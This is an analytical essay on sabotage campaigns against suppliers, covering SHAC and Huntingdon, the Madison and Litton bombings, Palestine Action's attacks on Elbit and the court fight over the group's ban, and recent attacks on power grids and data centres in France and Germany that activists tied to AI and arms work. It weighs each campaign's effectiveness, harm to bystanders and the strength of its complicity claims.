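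Still, nobody in the campaign used lethal force. Ellefsen and Busher studied why. They interviewed 20 activists who had helped organise the campaign, a Huntingdon director, two police representatives and others, and spent seven weeks observing trials. They concluded that violence against people was very rare and almost always happened when someone tried to stop activists damaging property. The main exceptions came in February 2001, when attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his home and assaulted its marketing director on his doorstep. SHAC's spokeswoman condemned the attacks, but some prominent figures in the wider movement did not.

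Policing alone doesn't explain why the violence stayed limited. Some British animal rights militants had sent letter bombs in the 1980s and 1990s, but SHAC's early years were milder, even though the police response had not yet become severe. Ellefsen and Busher attribute this partly to the campaign's success, because activists saw no need for anything worse when companies were leaving after noisy protests. The underground cells also depended for direction on the open campaign, which would lose public sympathy if they killed someone. Many activists morally objected to harming any animal, including humans, though some defined harm so narrowly that they accepted arson.

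Some of the best evidence that activists restrained themselves comes from a case outside the SHAC campaign. In 2004 an underground group stole the remains of someone whose relatives owned a guinea pig farm, and the owners eventually agreed to stop breeding the animals. The theft got the activists what they wanted, but it disgusted the public and many in the movement, and activists never repeated it.

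Ellefsen and Busher didn't ask their interviewees directly about restraint, and most of the activists they interviewed came from the open side of the campaign, which had good reason to present it as restrained. Luck may also have played a part. According to industry figures, Britain had nine incidents with incendiary devices between 2005 and 2007, and someone who starts a fire can't be sure nobody will die in it. Less severe violence also doesn't necessarily mean less suffering. Ellefsen and Busher acknowledge that the growing number of smaller attacks, taken together, seemed to affect the targets more than the rarer, more serious attacks of earlier years.

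Repression at first made the violence worse and later helped to reduce it. One former organiser recalled that as the police clamped down on open protest, underground attacks became more frequent and more serious. Later, after long prison sentences and years without a victory, most activists in Britain moved away from violence. Their reasons included fear, exhaustion and a growing belief that they needed public support.

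### A near victory or a failure?

SHAC's admirers have some grounds for calling its campaign a success. Corporate Watch's *CRACKDOWN ON ANTI-CORPORATE DISSENT* called it perhaps the most effective campaign of its kind against animal experiments. Faunalytics' *Learning From A Landmark Animal Rights Campaign* summarises a study by Social Change Lab, a protest research group. The study credited SHAC's focus on a single company and its willingness to change tactics. A small group with little money had driven some of the world's largest financial firms away from a legal business. Huntingdon would probably have closed in 2001 without the American loan or the Bank of England account.

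But SHAC was only partly responsible for the near-collapse. Huntingdon had been losing money before the campaign began, and the loan happened to fall due in the campaign's first year. Once the company had new finance, the activists never again came close to causing its collapse, though they kept driving away partners for years.

Huntingdon said in 2014 that it had managed to grow even when extremism was at its height. Its revenue did rise every year from 1999 to 2003, from $94 million to $132 million, but Huntingdon did not mention its net losses of nearly $10 million in both 2000 and 2001. By 2008 revenue had reached $242 million, with an operating profit of $36 million, according to Life Sciences Research's *Form 10-K* for that year. Exchange rates account for some of the growth. In 2015 the firm merged with others to form Envigo, which continued to supply animals and services to researchers.

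The movement suffered heavily for the attempt. In May 2007, 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium. Parliament and Congress passed new laws against this kind of pressure on suppliers, and by SHAC's last years non-violent animal rights groups were strongly criticising it. Some of the restrictions also affected peaceful protesters. Corporate Watch's *Test Case against anti-corporate campaigners fails at the Old Bailey* (2013) reported that two people were charged with breaching an injunction after a loud protest at Huntingdon's stall at a university careers fair, and that the charges were not dropped until June 2013. When SHAC closed in 2014, it blamed an "onslaught of government repression".

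There is no sign that the campaign reduced animal testing at Huntingdon or drove the work out of Britain. The company's British workforce grew from 1,205 in 2002 to 1,303 in 2008, while its smaller American workforce grew from 224 to 333. But revenue and staff numbers don't measure how many animals were used, and one company's growth can't show what happened across the industry. The campaign may have slowed growth. Stollery, writing for RUSI, feared that drug companies would respond by moving to countries such as Singapore, but that would have moved the testing without necessarily reducing the number of animals used.

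Closing Huntingdon might not have changed the total much either. Almost all its work for drug companies existed because regulators required safety tests before people took new medicines. Those companies could have used their own laboratories or gone to rivals such as Covance and Charles River. In 2003 Huntingdon's new orders fell by 8 per cent after adjusting for exchange rates, partly, the company said, because competitors had opened more laboratory space.

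## What did attacks on arms suppliers achieve?

SHAC targeted firms that helped a laboratory stay in business. Arms suppliers face a more serious accusation, that their products will kill people. Groups attacked arms suppliers on those grounds in the United States in 1970, Canada in 1982 and Britain from 2020.

On 24 August 1970 four young opponents of the Vietnam War set off a bomb outside Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, targeting the Army Mathematics Research Center, which occupied several floors. On 14 October 1982 members of Direct Action, the Canadian group better known as the Squamish Five, bombed the Litton plant in Toronto. Palestine Action began its British campaign in 2020 against Elbit Systems UK, whose Israeli parent company is a major supplier to the Israeli military.

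### How close were the targets to the harm?

Litton had the clearest link, because nobody disputed that its plant made a part that guided cruise missiles to their targets. But the missiles were for a nuclear war that hadn't started, so Direct Action was trying to prevent a possible catastrophe and couldn't point to anyone the plant's products had killed.

The mathematicians in Madison worked for an army that was fighting a war. The US Army had financed their centre since the 1950s, and the contract required them to spend part of their time on Army problems. The director, Barkley Rosser, played down the military work, but the student newspaper, the *Daily Cardinal*, obtained the centre's reports to the Army and argued that some of its advice was useful for fighting insurgents in Vietnam. The accusation that the centre helped the war therefore had a basis. However, much of the centre's work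 was on general methods such as splines, smooth curves that engineers use to design car bodies as well as aircraft, and it would be hard to link that work to any particular death in Vietnam.

Palestine Action had a stronger case against Elbit, the company it most wanted to close. *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026), the High Court judgment on the group's later ban, describes Elbit's parent company as Israel's largest military manufacturer. But Elbit and its subsidiaries had 16 sites in Britain, and some of their work was for Britain's armed forces. The parent company's role in the war in Gaza doesn't show what any one of those sites contributed to the war.

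The High Court found that the group also targeted any organisation it considered to be enabling Elbit's British business, including banks, insurers and landlords. The government listed charities, universities and public buildings among the group's targets as well. In May 2025 the group claimed responsibility for an attack on a Jewish-owned business in north London, in which the attackers smashed the glass front and painted "drop Elbit".

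Some attacks damaged equipment with little visible connection to Gaza. In 2022 activists attacked a factory in Glasgow owned by Thales, a French defence company that had worked with Elbit on a British army drone. According to the home secretary's statement to Parliament, the attack caused more than £1 million of damage, including to parts essential to submarines.

The break-in at the Royal Air Force base at Brize Norton on 20 June 2025 raises the same difficulty. Three activists damaged two Voyager aircraft, at an estimated cost of £7 million. The group said that Britain was sending military cargo and refuelling American and Israeli fighter jets. Israel's fighters can't take fuel from a Voyager, because they need a rigid boom and Voyagers use a trailing hose. Cargo flights are therefore the more plausible connection. A Home Office director told the courts that the RAF also uses Voyagers for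 medical evacuation and disaster response.

### Who was hurt?

The Wisconsin bomb killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physicist, and injured three other people. Fassnacht, who had three young children, was working overnight on superconductivity and had no part in the centre's work. The bombers had assumed the building would be empty, and their telephone warning reached the police only minutes before the explosion. The physics department, which shared the building, suffered far more damage than the centre did, and some physicists lost years of research.

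Direct Action tried harder to avoid casualties but still injured ten people, including police officers, Litton workers and passers-by. Its members telephoned a warning, but the bomb exploded several minutes early, before anyone had cleared the area. In a statement, the group apologised for the injuries and admitted mistakes but stood by its decision to sabotage the plant. Ann Hansen, one of the bombers, describes in her memoir *Direct Action* (2001) her horror when she learned that people were hurt, but she doesn't renounce the politics behind the bombing.

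Both groups had to guess who would be in or near a building at night. Direct Action also relied on a timer and on how a guard would react to a telephone call. When those guesses were wrong, the people harmed were those nearest the building, and hardly any of them had a say in what the company supplied.

Nobody has died in Palestine Action's campaign, but the courts rejected its claim to be non-violent. The sheriff who sentenced the Glasgow attackers said staff panicked when activists threw pyrotechnics and smoke bombs into the area where workers were evacuating. The government's terrorism analysts assessed that activists used violence and weapons against security staff and police during a break-in at an Elbit site near Bristol in August 2024.

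Jewish groups also disagree about how activists chose their victims. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reported that two Jewish organisations told the court that activists had attacked Jewish charities and Jewish-owned businesses, and that British Jews were especially vulnerable to the group. The Jewish Bloc, a set of Jewish groups that campaign for Palestinians, called this a misrepresentation that confused opposition to Israel with antisemitism. Both can be partly right. Activists may target a landlord solely for its supposed link to Elbit, and the people who work there may still have good reason to fear that they were targeted because they are Jewish.

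### What changed in the supply?

The Army's mathematics centre moved to another building and went on working for the Army into the 1980s. Its staff also published much of their work, so the Army could keep using those methods even if the centre's offices were destroyed. An attack on a motor factory doesn't have this problem.

There is some testimony that the supplier bombed in Toronto lost business because of the attack. Accounts sympathetic to Direct Action quote Ronald Keating, the president of Litton's Canadian company, speaking after it lost a bid for guidance work on a newer cruise missile. He complained that protesters were making American customers nervous and that nobody had bombed his competitors. This fits the deterrence route, except that the bombing frightened the customer, which began to doubt its supplier.

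But Keating's remark is weak evidence. An executive who has lost a bid has a motive to blame outsiders rather than his own price or design. He was also complaining about protesters in general, and peaceful activists had been demonstrating at the plant since before the bombing. Litton kept making guidance parts for the existing missile, and the US Air Force eventually got the newer missile. In July 1983, nine months after the explosion, Canada agreed to let the United States test cruise missiles over its territory.

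Palestine Action can claim more. Activists repeatedly occupied and damaged Elbit's plant in Oldham, and in January 2022 the company sold the power electronics business there to TT Electronics, a British manufacturer, for £9 million. The group claimed a victory, while Elbit said the sale was part of a reorganisation. These explanations could both be true, since a company that is reorganising may well start with the site that is most expensive to guard. But TT Electronics wanted the business partly for its defence customers, and it continued making the equipment after Elbit left Oldham.

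Elbit also left its London office in 2022. In September 2025, two months after the ban, the *Guardian* reported that one of its Bristol sites appeared to have closed with years left on the lease. Elbit gave no explanation. The closure is consistent with the campaign's account, but also with an ordinary move to other premises.

Palestine Action said it had driven away partners of Elbit, including a recruitment agency and the freight company Kuehne+Nagel. Barclays had disappeared from the published list of Elbit's shareholders by late 2024, after attacks on its branches. The bank had always said it held such shares for clients. A shareholder who sells on the stock market takes no money out of the company, because another investor buys the shares. Losing an insurer could do far more damage, because British law requires employers to insure against injuries to their staff. Elbit's British business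 kept running, so it evidently still had cover.

The company as a whole grew every year. These figures are from Elbit's annual results and cover the last full years before the ban.

| Year | Events in Britain | Elbit's worldwide revenue | Orders not yet delivered at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Palestine Action begins its campaign | $4.66 billion | $11.0 billion |
| 2021 | Activists repeatedly target the Oldham plant | $5.28 billion | $13.7 billion |
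| 2022 | Elbit sells the Oldham business and leaves its London office | $5.51 billion | $15.1 billion |
| 2023 | The group publishes a manual encouraging secret cells | $5.97 billion | $17.8 billion |
| 2024 | Activists attack Elbit sites in Kent and near Bristol | $6.83 billion | $22.6 billion |

Elbit's revenue rose by 47 per cent in four years and its order book doubled. Huda Ammori, one of Palestine Action's founders, said in February 2026 that the group had cost the company millions of pounds in profits, according to AEJ UK's *UK government ban on Palestine Action ruled unlawful*. That could be true without being visible in the table, because a loss of £10 million would have been about 0.2 per cent of Elbit's revenue in 2024 and about 4 per cent of its net profit.

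The totals show that the campaign did not seriously weaken Elbit, which supplies the Israeli military, but they don't prove that the campaign failed. European governments were buying more weapons after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Israel ordered more after October 2023, and Elbit bought an American company in 2021. Without the attacks, Elbit might have grown faster in Britain.

Closing every Elbit site in Britain wouldn't have cut off much of Israel's supply. The British government estimated that Britain provided less than 1 per cent of Israel's defence imports. In the earlier model of a supplier's departure, harm can fall by at most that share, and by less if other suppliers replace the parts. The value of imports is an imperfect guide to their importance, because a cheap part can be hard to replace. When the government suspended about 30 of some 350 arms export licences for Israel in September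 2024, it exempted most parts for the F-35 fighter, saying that a halt would disrupt the aircraft's worldwide supply. So the British goods that would have been hardest to replace were mostly not Elbit's.

The suspension covered some drone parts, and may have affected more of the trade than the break-ins did. The government said it acted because there was a clear risk that Israel would use the items in serious violations of the law of war. Lawyers, human rights groups and peaceful marchers had been making that argument for months. Palestine Action may have helped keep the subject in the news, but nobody has isolated its effect.

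### From prosecuting bombers to banning a group

The American and Canadian authorities treated the bombings as crimes by individuals. Karleton Armstrong, who led the Wisconsin attack, pleaded guilty in 1973. At his sentencing hearing, his lawyers called witnesses, including the historian Howard Zinn, to testify about the war. The judge sentenced him to 23 years, and he served about seven. Two of the others received seven-year sentences, and the police never found the fourth, Leo Burt. Former activists in Madison have often said that Fassnacht's death weakened the local antiwar movement, but American troops were already leaving Vietnam, so protest would probably have declined anyway.

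In Canada, police hunting for the Litton bombers searched the homes and offices of peace campaigners who had nothing to do with the attack. They arrested the five members of Direct Action in January 1983, and Hansen received a life sentence.

Britain also prosecuted individual members of Palestine Action, and in July 2025 it banned the group. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the home secretary may ban, or "proscribe", an organisation that she believes is concerned in terrorism. The Act's definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property, even without violence to people, if the purpose is to advance a political cause and to influence the government or intimidate a section of the public. The definition makes no exception for damage to a company that is in fact supplying a war.

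Officials had been working on the ban on Palestine Action for months before the Brize Norton break-in. A group of experts from across government recommended it unanimously in March 2025, and the home secretary, Yvette Cooper, accepted the recommendation in May. She then paused the process to get more information, and confirmed the decision on the day of the break-in. The ban took effect on 5 July. Since then, belonging to the group or inviting support for it has carried a sentence of up to 14 years in prison, and displaying a sign supporting it a sentence of up to six months.

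### The government's case

The government argued that prosecuting individuals came too late and left the organisation intact. The group's *Underground Manual*, published in late 2023, encouraged members to form small secret cells and avoid detection. Counter-terrorism police advised that charges against individual activists didn't cover the planning, training and fundraising behind the attacks. A ban would let them prosecute the group as a network and cut off its money.

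Ministers also pointed to the trend in the group's actions. Officials counted 158 direct actions by the group between August 2024 and June 2025, 28 of which caused significant damage, and police made 159 arrests over the same period. Cooper told Parliament that the group had attacked firms that supply Ukraine, NATO and Britain's own forces, and that its members had shown they were willing to use violence. She said the ban would not affect people who campaigned peacefully for Palestinians.

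Activists who attack an arms factory over its contract with Israel may unintentionally affect its other customers, including some whose wars the activists have no view about or even support.

### The civil-liberties case

Ammori's lawyers argued that the ban was unprecedented. The government's advisers had told Cooper they knew of no earlier ban based on serious damage to property. Police had counted 385 direct actions by the group since 2020, and officials classed only three, in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol, as terrorism. Burglary, criminal damage and violent disorder were already crimes, and conspiracy charges let the police act before an attack. Companies could also, in principle, ask a court for injunctions, as those targeted by SHAC had done.

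The figure of three in 385 is accurate but understates the campaign's severity. Officials had judged that 28 of the 158 most recent actions, roughly one in six, caused significant damage, and most of those 28 did not meet the legal definition of terrorism. The High Court, though sympathetic to Ammori on other points, declined to treat the three attacks as outliers.

A better objection to the ban is that it falls on people who hold up a sign supporting Palestine Action but have damaged nothing and may never have met anyone who did. Amnesty International, Liberty and the United Nations expert on human rights and counter-terrorism all intervened in the case. *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court, some protesters arrested* (Tobin, 2026) reported more than 3,600 arrests linked to support for the group between the ban and June 2026, over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain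 since 11 September 2001. The total had passed 4,000 by November. A campaign group that organises the demonstrations put it at about 4,200 (Al-Monitor, *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court*, 2026). The novelist Sally Rooney's books can no longer go on sale in Britain because she planned to give royalties to the group.

By comparison, police had made 159 arrests over the group's own actions in the ten months before June 2025. So the ban shifted much of the police effort from people accused of damaging factories to people holding placards. Supporters of the ban can reply that the placard-holders knowingly broke the law, and that the ban was meant to make attacks rarer, which the number of arrests doesn't measure.

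### What the courts decided

In February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban unlawful. The judges called the group an organisation that promoted its cause through crime, and rejected the comparison with civil disobedience. But they held that Cooper had departed from her own policy by treating the extra powers a ban would bring as a reason to impose it. They also thought the ban was disproportionate. The High Court's *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an official summary, explains that the group's few terrorist acts had not reached the scale and persistence needed to justify a ban, and that the ordinary criminal law remained available. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed.

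Five Court of Appeal judges reversed that decision on 15 June in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). They held that the home secretary could consider the practical benefits of a ban. They also faulted the High Court for looking only at past acts of terrorism, when the question was what the whole group was likely to do next. They accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on law-abiding people who might now be afraid to protest for Palestinians at all. They gave weight to the home secretary's judgement on national security, though they conceded her decision may have been borderline.

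The two courts therefore agreed about most of the facts. They disagreed about how serious a campaign has to become before the state may punish people for expressing support for it, and about how far judges should defer to a minister on that point. The evidence about Elbit doesn't settle either question.

The accusation of complicity got very little attention. Ammori's written case asked the judges to weigh allegations that the targeted companies were helping Israel to violate international law, but her lawyers didn't develop the point in oral argument. The Court of Appeal said only that, even if Israel's violations were proved, the complicity of Elbit and the other targets would be "a matter of great contention". The judges also dismissed a comparison with an animal rights campaign, evidently SHAC's, that had ended in 2014 without a ban. Their reason was that officials had never assessed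 that group as being concerned in terrorism, which is a little circular because it rests on what earlier officials had decided to assess.

The criminal trials have produced mixed results. A Scottish court jailed the Glasgow attackers. In early February 2026 a jury acquitted six people of aggravated burglary over the break-in near Bristol, Middle East Eye reported. The jury could not reach verdicts on charges of criminal damage and violent disorder, and prosecutors said they would seek a retrial. One defendant was also charged with causing grievous bodily harm with intent, for allegedly striking a police officer with a sledgehammer. Another defendant, Zoe Rogers, said the acquittals exposed the ban as a farce. The acquittals don't settle whether the ban was justified, because a jury has to be sure that a particular person committed a particular crime, whereas a home secretary needs only a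 reasonable belief about an organisation. Ammori never challenged the assessment that the group was concerned in terrorism. By June 2026 more than 700 other cases connected with Palestine Action were waiting in the courts of England and Wales.

The Supreme Court heard Ammori's final appeal on 4 and 5 November 2026. Her barrister, Raza Husain, said the group's objectives were in line with liberal democratic values. The government's barrister, James Eadie, replied that serious damage to property could be terrorism even if nobody meant to endanger life. The Jewish Chronicle reported that the judges reserved their decision after hearing further arguments in private.

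## How have saboteurs linked chips, data centres and power lines to distant harms?

Saboteurs blamed computer companies for distant harms decades before AI became a political issue. CLODO, a clandestine French group whose name stood for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers, attacked computer firms between 1980 and 1983. Its members said they worked in computing and that the powerful used computers to keep files on people and control them. In October 1983, after the United States invaded Grenada, CLODO attacked offices of the American manufacturer Sperry in Toulouse and left a slogan calling the company an accomplice. The group's reasoning resembled that of the Litton bombers a year earlier, although Sperry's computers had many uses besides war.

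Since 2022, saboteurs in France and Germany have made similar accusations against chip makers, a data-centre company and arms factories. But they usually damaged electricity supplies that those companies shared with many other customers.

### Whom did the damage reach?

Most of what follows about the French cases comes from Lubrano, who reports the attackers' accusations without checking them. The table's second and third columns therefore give the attackers' view.

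| Attack | Harm alleged | Who got the blame | What the attackers damaged | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenoble, 2022 | Enslavement and policing | Two chip companies | Power supply | Thousands of people, hundreds of businesses |
| Grünheide, March 2024 | The politics of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk | Tesla | Power supply | 12,000 workers evacuated; other firms, a clinic and homes lost power |
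| Cannes, May 2025 | Unspecified harm from technology | The film festival and local technology factories | Power supply | About 160,000 homes |
| Berlin-Adlershof, September 2025 | Work for the arms industry | Firms in a technology park | Power supply | About 50,000 households and businesses |
| Meudon, November 2025 | Mass surveillance, border control and killing in Gaza | Equinix, a data-centre company | Construction site of an AI campus | No one outside the company, in Lubrano's account |
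| Berlin-Lichterfelde, January 2026 | Destruction of the environment and digital control | The fossil fuel economy and AI, with no single company | Power supply | 45,000 households, over 2,200 businesses, 74 care homes |
| Near Bourges, April 2026 | War | Arms factories | Power supply | The factories; no figure for other customers |
| Berlin-Marzahn, October 2026 | Military use of civilian technology | Three technology companies | Power supply | 19 businesses |

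The attack on Tesla's car plant at Grünheide, outside Berlin, stopped production for several days, and Tesla, the company the attackers blamed, put its losses at several hundred million euros. But the attack also cut power to a clinic and homes across Berlin and the neighbouring state of Brandenburg, according to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament. In Adlershof, estimates of the damage ran to €70 million, as Mandurino reported in *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (2026).

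The Marzahn attack affected far fewer people. A previously unknown group calling itself Kinder des Zorns (Children of Wrath) claimed responsibility. Steinmüller (2026) reported in *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* that the group named three companies because they make dual-use products, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. In response to questions from two members of the far-right AfD party, the Berlin government later said that 19 business customers had lost power for 106 minutes and that it knew of no injuries (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Linksextremistischer Brandanschlag auf die Stromversorgung in der Nacht zum 5. Oktober 2026*, 2026). At least 16 of those customers were businesses that the group hadn't accused of anything.

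### Are the accusations true?

The accusation against the factories near Bourges is the easiest to accept, since they make weapons and the attackers objected to weapons. Lubrano (2026) reported in *A Silent Escalation* that the sabotage cut off their power. Around the same time, anarchists attacked the construction site of a university technology centre in Pisa, Italy, and denounced links between research and war. Lubrano doesn't say which wars the Bourges attackers had in mind. That matters for judging them, because a French arms factory might supply the French army, a country defending itself against invasion, or a government that is bombing civilians.

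Connecting Equinix to a war takes more steps. The company rents out space, power and network connections, and its customers run their own computers in its buildings. The anarchists who set fire to the construction site of its AI campus at Meudon, near Paris, asserted that it collaborates with the companies behind AI-driven surveillance and the weapons used in Gaza. To establish this, they would need to show that a particular customer did the military work, that it used computers in an Equinix building, and that Equinix knew or should have known. Lubrano reports no evidence on any of these points. The campus can't have contributed to the war, because it was unfinished. At most, the attackers were punishing the company for what happened in its other buildings or trying to prevent a future harm.

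The Grenoble accusation is true in a weak sense that isn't very useful. Police surveillance systems need chips, as do ambulances and washing machines. Unless the two companies designed products for the police or sold the police unusually large quantities of chips, the same accusation would apply to most of the semiconductor industry.

The label "dual-use" is similarly weak evidence against the companies in Marzahn. It describes what a product could be used for, and a company can make dual-use goods without any military customers.

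The complaint about AI and electricity has a firmer basis. Veilleux-Lepage cites an MIT estimate that the world's data centres used 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022 and might approach 1,050 by the end of 2026. These figures include data centres used for banking and video streaming as well as AI, and they don't show who was using the cables that burned in Berlin.

### What happened in Lichterfelde?

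On 3 January 2026, in freezing weather, arsonists damaged cables connected to a gas-fired power station in Lichterfelde, in south-west Berlin. The attack cut power to homes where about 100,000 people lived, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*. The grid operator reconnected roughly 10,000 households within a day, but most customers had to wait until 7 January, making it the city's longest blackout since 1945.

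Hospitals ran on emergency generators. The authorities turned buses into heated shelters and opened swimming pools day and night so that people could shower. About 20 schools were still closed on the fourth day, according to DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026). OSW mentions reports that it was difficult to move patients and find places for elderly people to stay.

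The blackout seems to have had little effect on data centres. The trade publication DataCenterDynamics found no major reports of interruptions, and the operator NorthC told its journalists that it hadn't been affected (*Activists responsible for Berlin power cuts cite data centers in pamphlet*, 8 January 2026, available from BeBeez). Companies don't always publicise outages, so a smaller interruption may have gone unnoticed. But data centres probably suffered less than households, because they normally have backup generators and most flats don't.

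It isn't clear that the attack hurt the fossil fuel economy either. Some buildings replaced grid electricity with power from emergency generators, which soldiers had to help refuel. The city owns the grid operator, which had to repair the cables.

The Volcano Group's statement nevertheless gave AI a prominent place. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* quotes its complaints about AI's "insatiable" energy demands and about smart cities that would let governments control people more closely. The group called on others to sabotage "the datacentres, the chip industry and its suppliers", so it treated companies along the supply chain as complicit, at least on paper. But it also called for attacks on villas, yachts, spaceships and golf courses, and such a broad list of targets doesn't explain why it chose these cables.

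The group apologised to "less affluent and vulnerable" residents, who it said were not the intended targets. It had little sympathy for the area's villa owners and claimed to have chosen wealthier districts deliberately. On 8 January it expressed regret about the effect on ordinary Berliners and said that, if it had known the full consequences, it would have picked a warmer time of year. This is a strange apology, because a summer blackout would also have hit tens of thousands of people whom the group didn't blame for anything.

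On 7 January, people who said they were the original Volcano Group, which had sabotaged a railway in Berlin in 2011, published a separate statement. They disowned the Lichterfelde attack and every other recent action in the group's name. They wrote that they had opposed German military deployments and arms exports, and that their actions were "not against basic social services". They were right that the aims had changed, but the methods differed less than they suggested, because the railway also carried commuters.

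No one has verified who wrote that letter. Computer Weekly notes that it is just as hard to identify who wrote the statements claiming the attack, although Berlin's police regard the original claim as authentic. OSW describes the Volcano Group as a collection of independent cells without a hierarchy, so two sets of people could both use the name sincerely, and neither would have the authority to expel the other.

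### What have investigators found?

Federal prosecutors took up the Lichterfelde case on 6 January as a terrorism investigation. According to OSW, the German security services thought a foreign state was unlikely to be involved. Later that month the government offered a reward of up to €1 million (Guilbert, *Germany offers €1 million reward for information on Berlin power grid attack*, 2026). By mid-July the police had checked hundreds of tips without a breakthrough (Koch-Klaucke, *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin*, 2026). Four days after that article, Mandurino, citing *Welt am Sonntag*, reported that the Federal Criminal Police Office had identified suspects, but she gave no details about them and mentioned no arrests.

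Investigators have made more visible progress on Adlershof. They suspect four people aged 28 to 36 from the far-left scene. In March 2026 police searched 17 flats and other premises in four German towns and cities and seized phones and other devices. The suspects have gone to court to get the devices back, and if they win, prosecutors may not be able to use the contents as evidence. The news agency dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026) reported that the investigation was still going on a year after the attack.

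Police don't know who was responsible for the Marzahn attack, but they think the motive was left-wing. The Berlin government said it had no information about Kinder des Zorns and declined to say whether the claim was authentic. For now, explanations of why the attackers chose these sites rely heavily on statements they wrote for the public.

The political consequences of the Lichterfelde blackout had little to do with AI. Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, had played tennis on the day of the attack and made false claims about coordinating the relief effort. After months of criticism, he withdrew as his party's leading candidate in the September election. OSW thought the AfD had benefited because it was the only party to organise help for residents. OSW also expected arguments about emergency planning and stricter rules for protecting infrastructure, but didn't mention any new debate about data centres'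 electricity use, which is some evidence that the attackers failed if they wanted to start one.

### Why did the attackers choose these targets?

In Meudon, the attackers burned property belonging to Equinix, the company they held responsible for surveillance and killing elsewhere. Because they blamed and damaged the same company, this is the clearest example of complicity-based targeting among the eight attacks.

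Near Bourges, the attackers blamed the arms factories but damaged the electrical facilities that supplied them. They targeted the facilities because the factories relied on them, and they wanted to stop these particular factories because they considered them complicit. The attacks in Grenoble and Marzahn fit the same pattern, and the attackers there also named specific companies.

In their questions, the AfD politicians quoted the Marzahn attackers as wanting to do lasting damage to Berlin's reputation as a place for technology and arms companies. If the quotation is accurate, the group also hoped to deter firms it hadn't attacked. An outage of less than two hours would be unlikely to deter them unless they expected many more.

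In Adlershof, the attackers described the firms in the business park as part of the military-industrial complex. Blaming the whole park is a loose way to assign complicity, because neighbouring firms can have different customers. It also makes a blackout that affects all of them easier to justify.

The Grünheide attack looks mainly symbolic. According to Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, the attackers acted because they opposed Musk, whom they called a "techno-fascist". Lubrano says the anarchists who attacked Tesla dealerships in 2025 saw the company as a symbol of surveillance, and of environmental damage that passes for green innovation. Anyone who objected to the Grünheide factory's effect on the local environment would also have had a direct reason to attack it. The Cannes attack was largely symbolic too.

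Lichterfelde is harder to classify. The attackers wrote that a destructive economy depends on the power grid, which is a functional reason for attacking it. But they also wrote that the attack would send a signal, which it could do without shutting down any data centre. They counted themselves as complicit in "an imperial lifestyle" at the expense of billions of people in poorer countries. That accusation covers most people in Europe, so it can't have done much to narrow the choice of target, and Lichterfelde shouldn't be counted as a typical complicity case.

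Lubrano explains most of these attacks by how anti-technology extremists see technology, rather than by complicity. He argues that they see it as a single "mega-machine" whose parts depend on one another. They attack infrastructure because they regard it as the machine's foundation, and some hope that enough damage would make the whole system collapse. They attack executives and researchers as the machine's representatives, following the old anarchist idea of "propaganda of the deed", in which one person's violence sets an example for others to copy.

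This account fits the language of the Lichterfelde statement well, but Meudon and Marzahn less well. Someone who wants all advanced technology to disappear has little reason to care which company has military customers. The people who disowned the Lichterfelde attack said they had opposed war, not technology. Lubrano himself warns that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists and that existing databases often list them under other headings. Nobody can yet say how often saboteurs choose a company for its contracts and how often they simply want to damage the technological system.

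### Why do the attacks on people in April 2026 belong elsewhere?

Two attacks in the United States in April 2026 also concerned AI or data centres, but neither was an attack on a supplier for a harm committed elsewhere. On 6 April someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Less than a week earlier, Gibson had supported a proposed data centre in his district, where residents were protesting about its effects on the environment and the neighbourhood. If the note reflects the motive, the attacker blamed Gibson for a local harm he had helped to approve, not for anything the data centre's customers might do abroad.

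Four days later, according to prosecutors, Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He then allegedly went to the company's headquarters and told security staff that he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside. He had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably lead to human extinction. On that view, OpenAI itself creates the danger, so its headquarters would be a direct target and Altman would be someone he held responsible.

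Investigators also reported finding a list of AI executives, board members and investors. Of these, investors are the closest to suppliers, because they provide the money others use to build AI. But Moreno-Gama isn't accused of attacking any investors, and Veilleux-Lepage cautioned in April that no court had yet established the allegations in either case.

Lubrano puts both incidents in the same broad category as the European sabotage. That makes sense for studying hostility to technology, but it can mislead a company assessing its own risk. If a cloud provider ended a military contract, people who attack companies they see as complicit in that military's actions would lose their reason to target it, but the change wouldn't reassure someone who fears human extinction or a resident who doesn't want the building next door.

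### How does the Amsterdam protest compare?

On 6 November 2026 activists in Amsterdam made an accusation of complicity by occupying the construction site of a data centre that Microsoft is due to lease. They caused no blackout or fire. eNCA's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026) reported several hundred activists and linked the action to a call for two days of protest across Europe. Dagblad010's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026) reported dozens of people on the site itself, and said that activists had already occupied and blocked it in June.

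Gore-Langton (2026), in *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*, called the occupiers pro-Palestinian and noted that Microsoft has acknowledged selling cloud and computing software to the Israeli military. The accusation against Microsoft therefore starts from a fact the company accepts, unlike the one against Equinix. That fact doesn't establish how the software was used, or that the new data centre would ever be used for the Israeli military.

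The protesters' reasons were as mixed as the saboteurs'. Geef Tegengas, a climate and justice group, organised the action, and Extinction Rebellion and others joined. Some activists hung a banner against data centres and AI in general.

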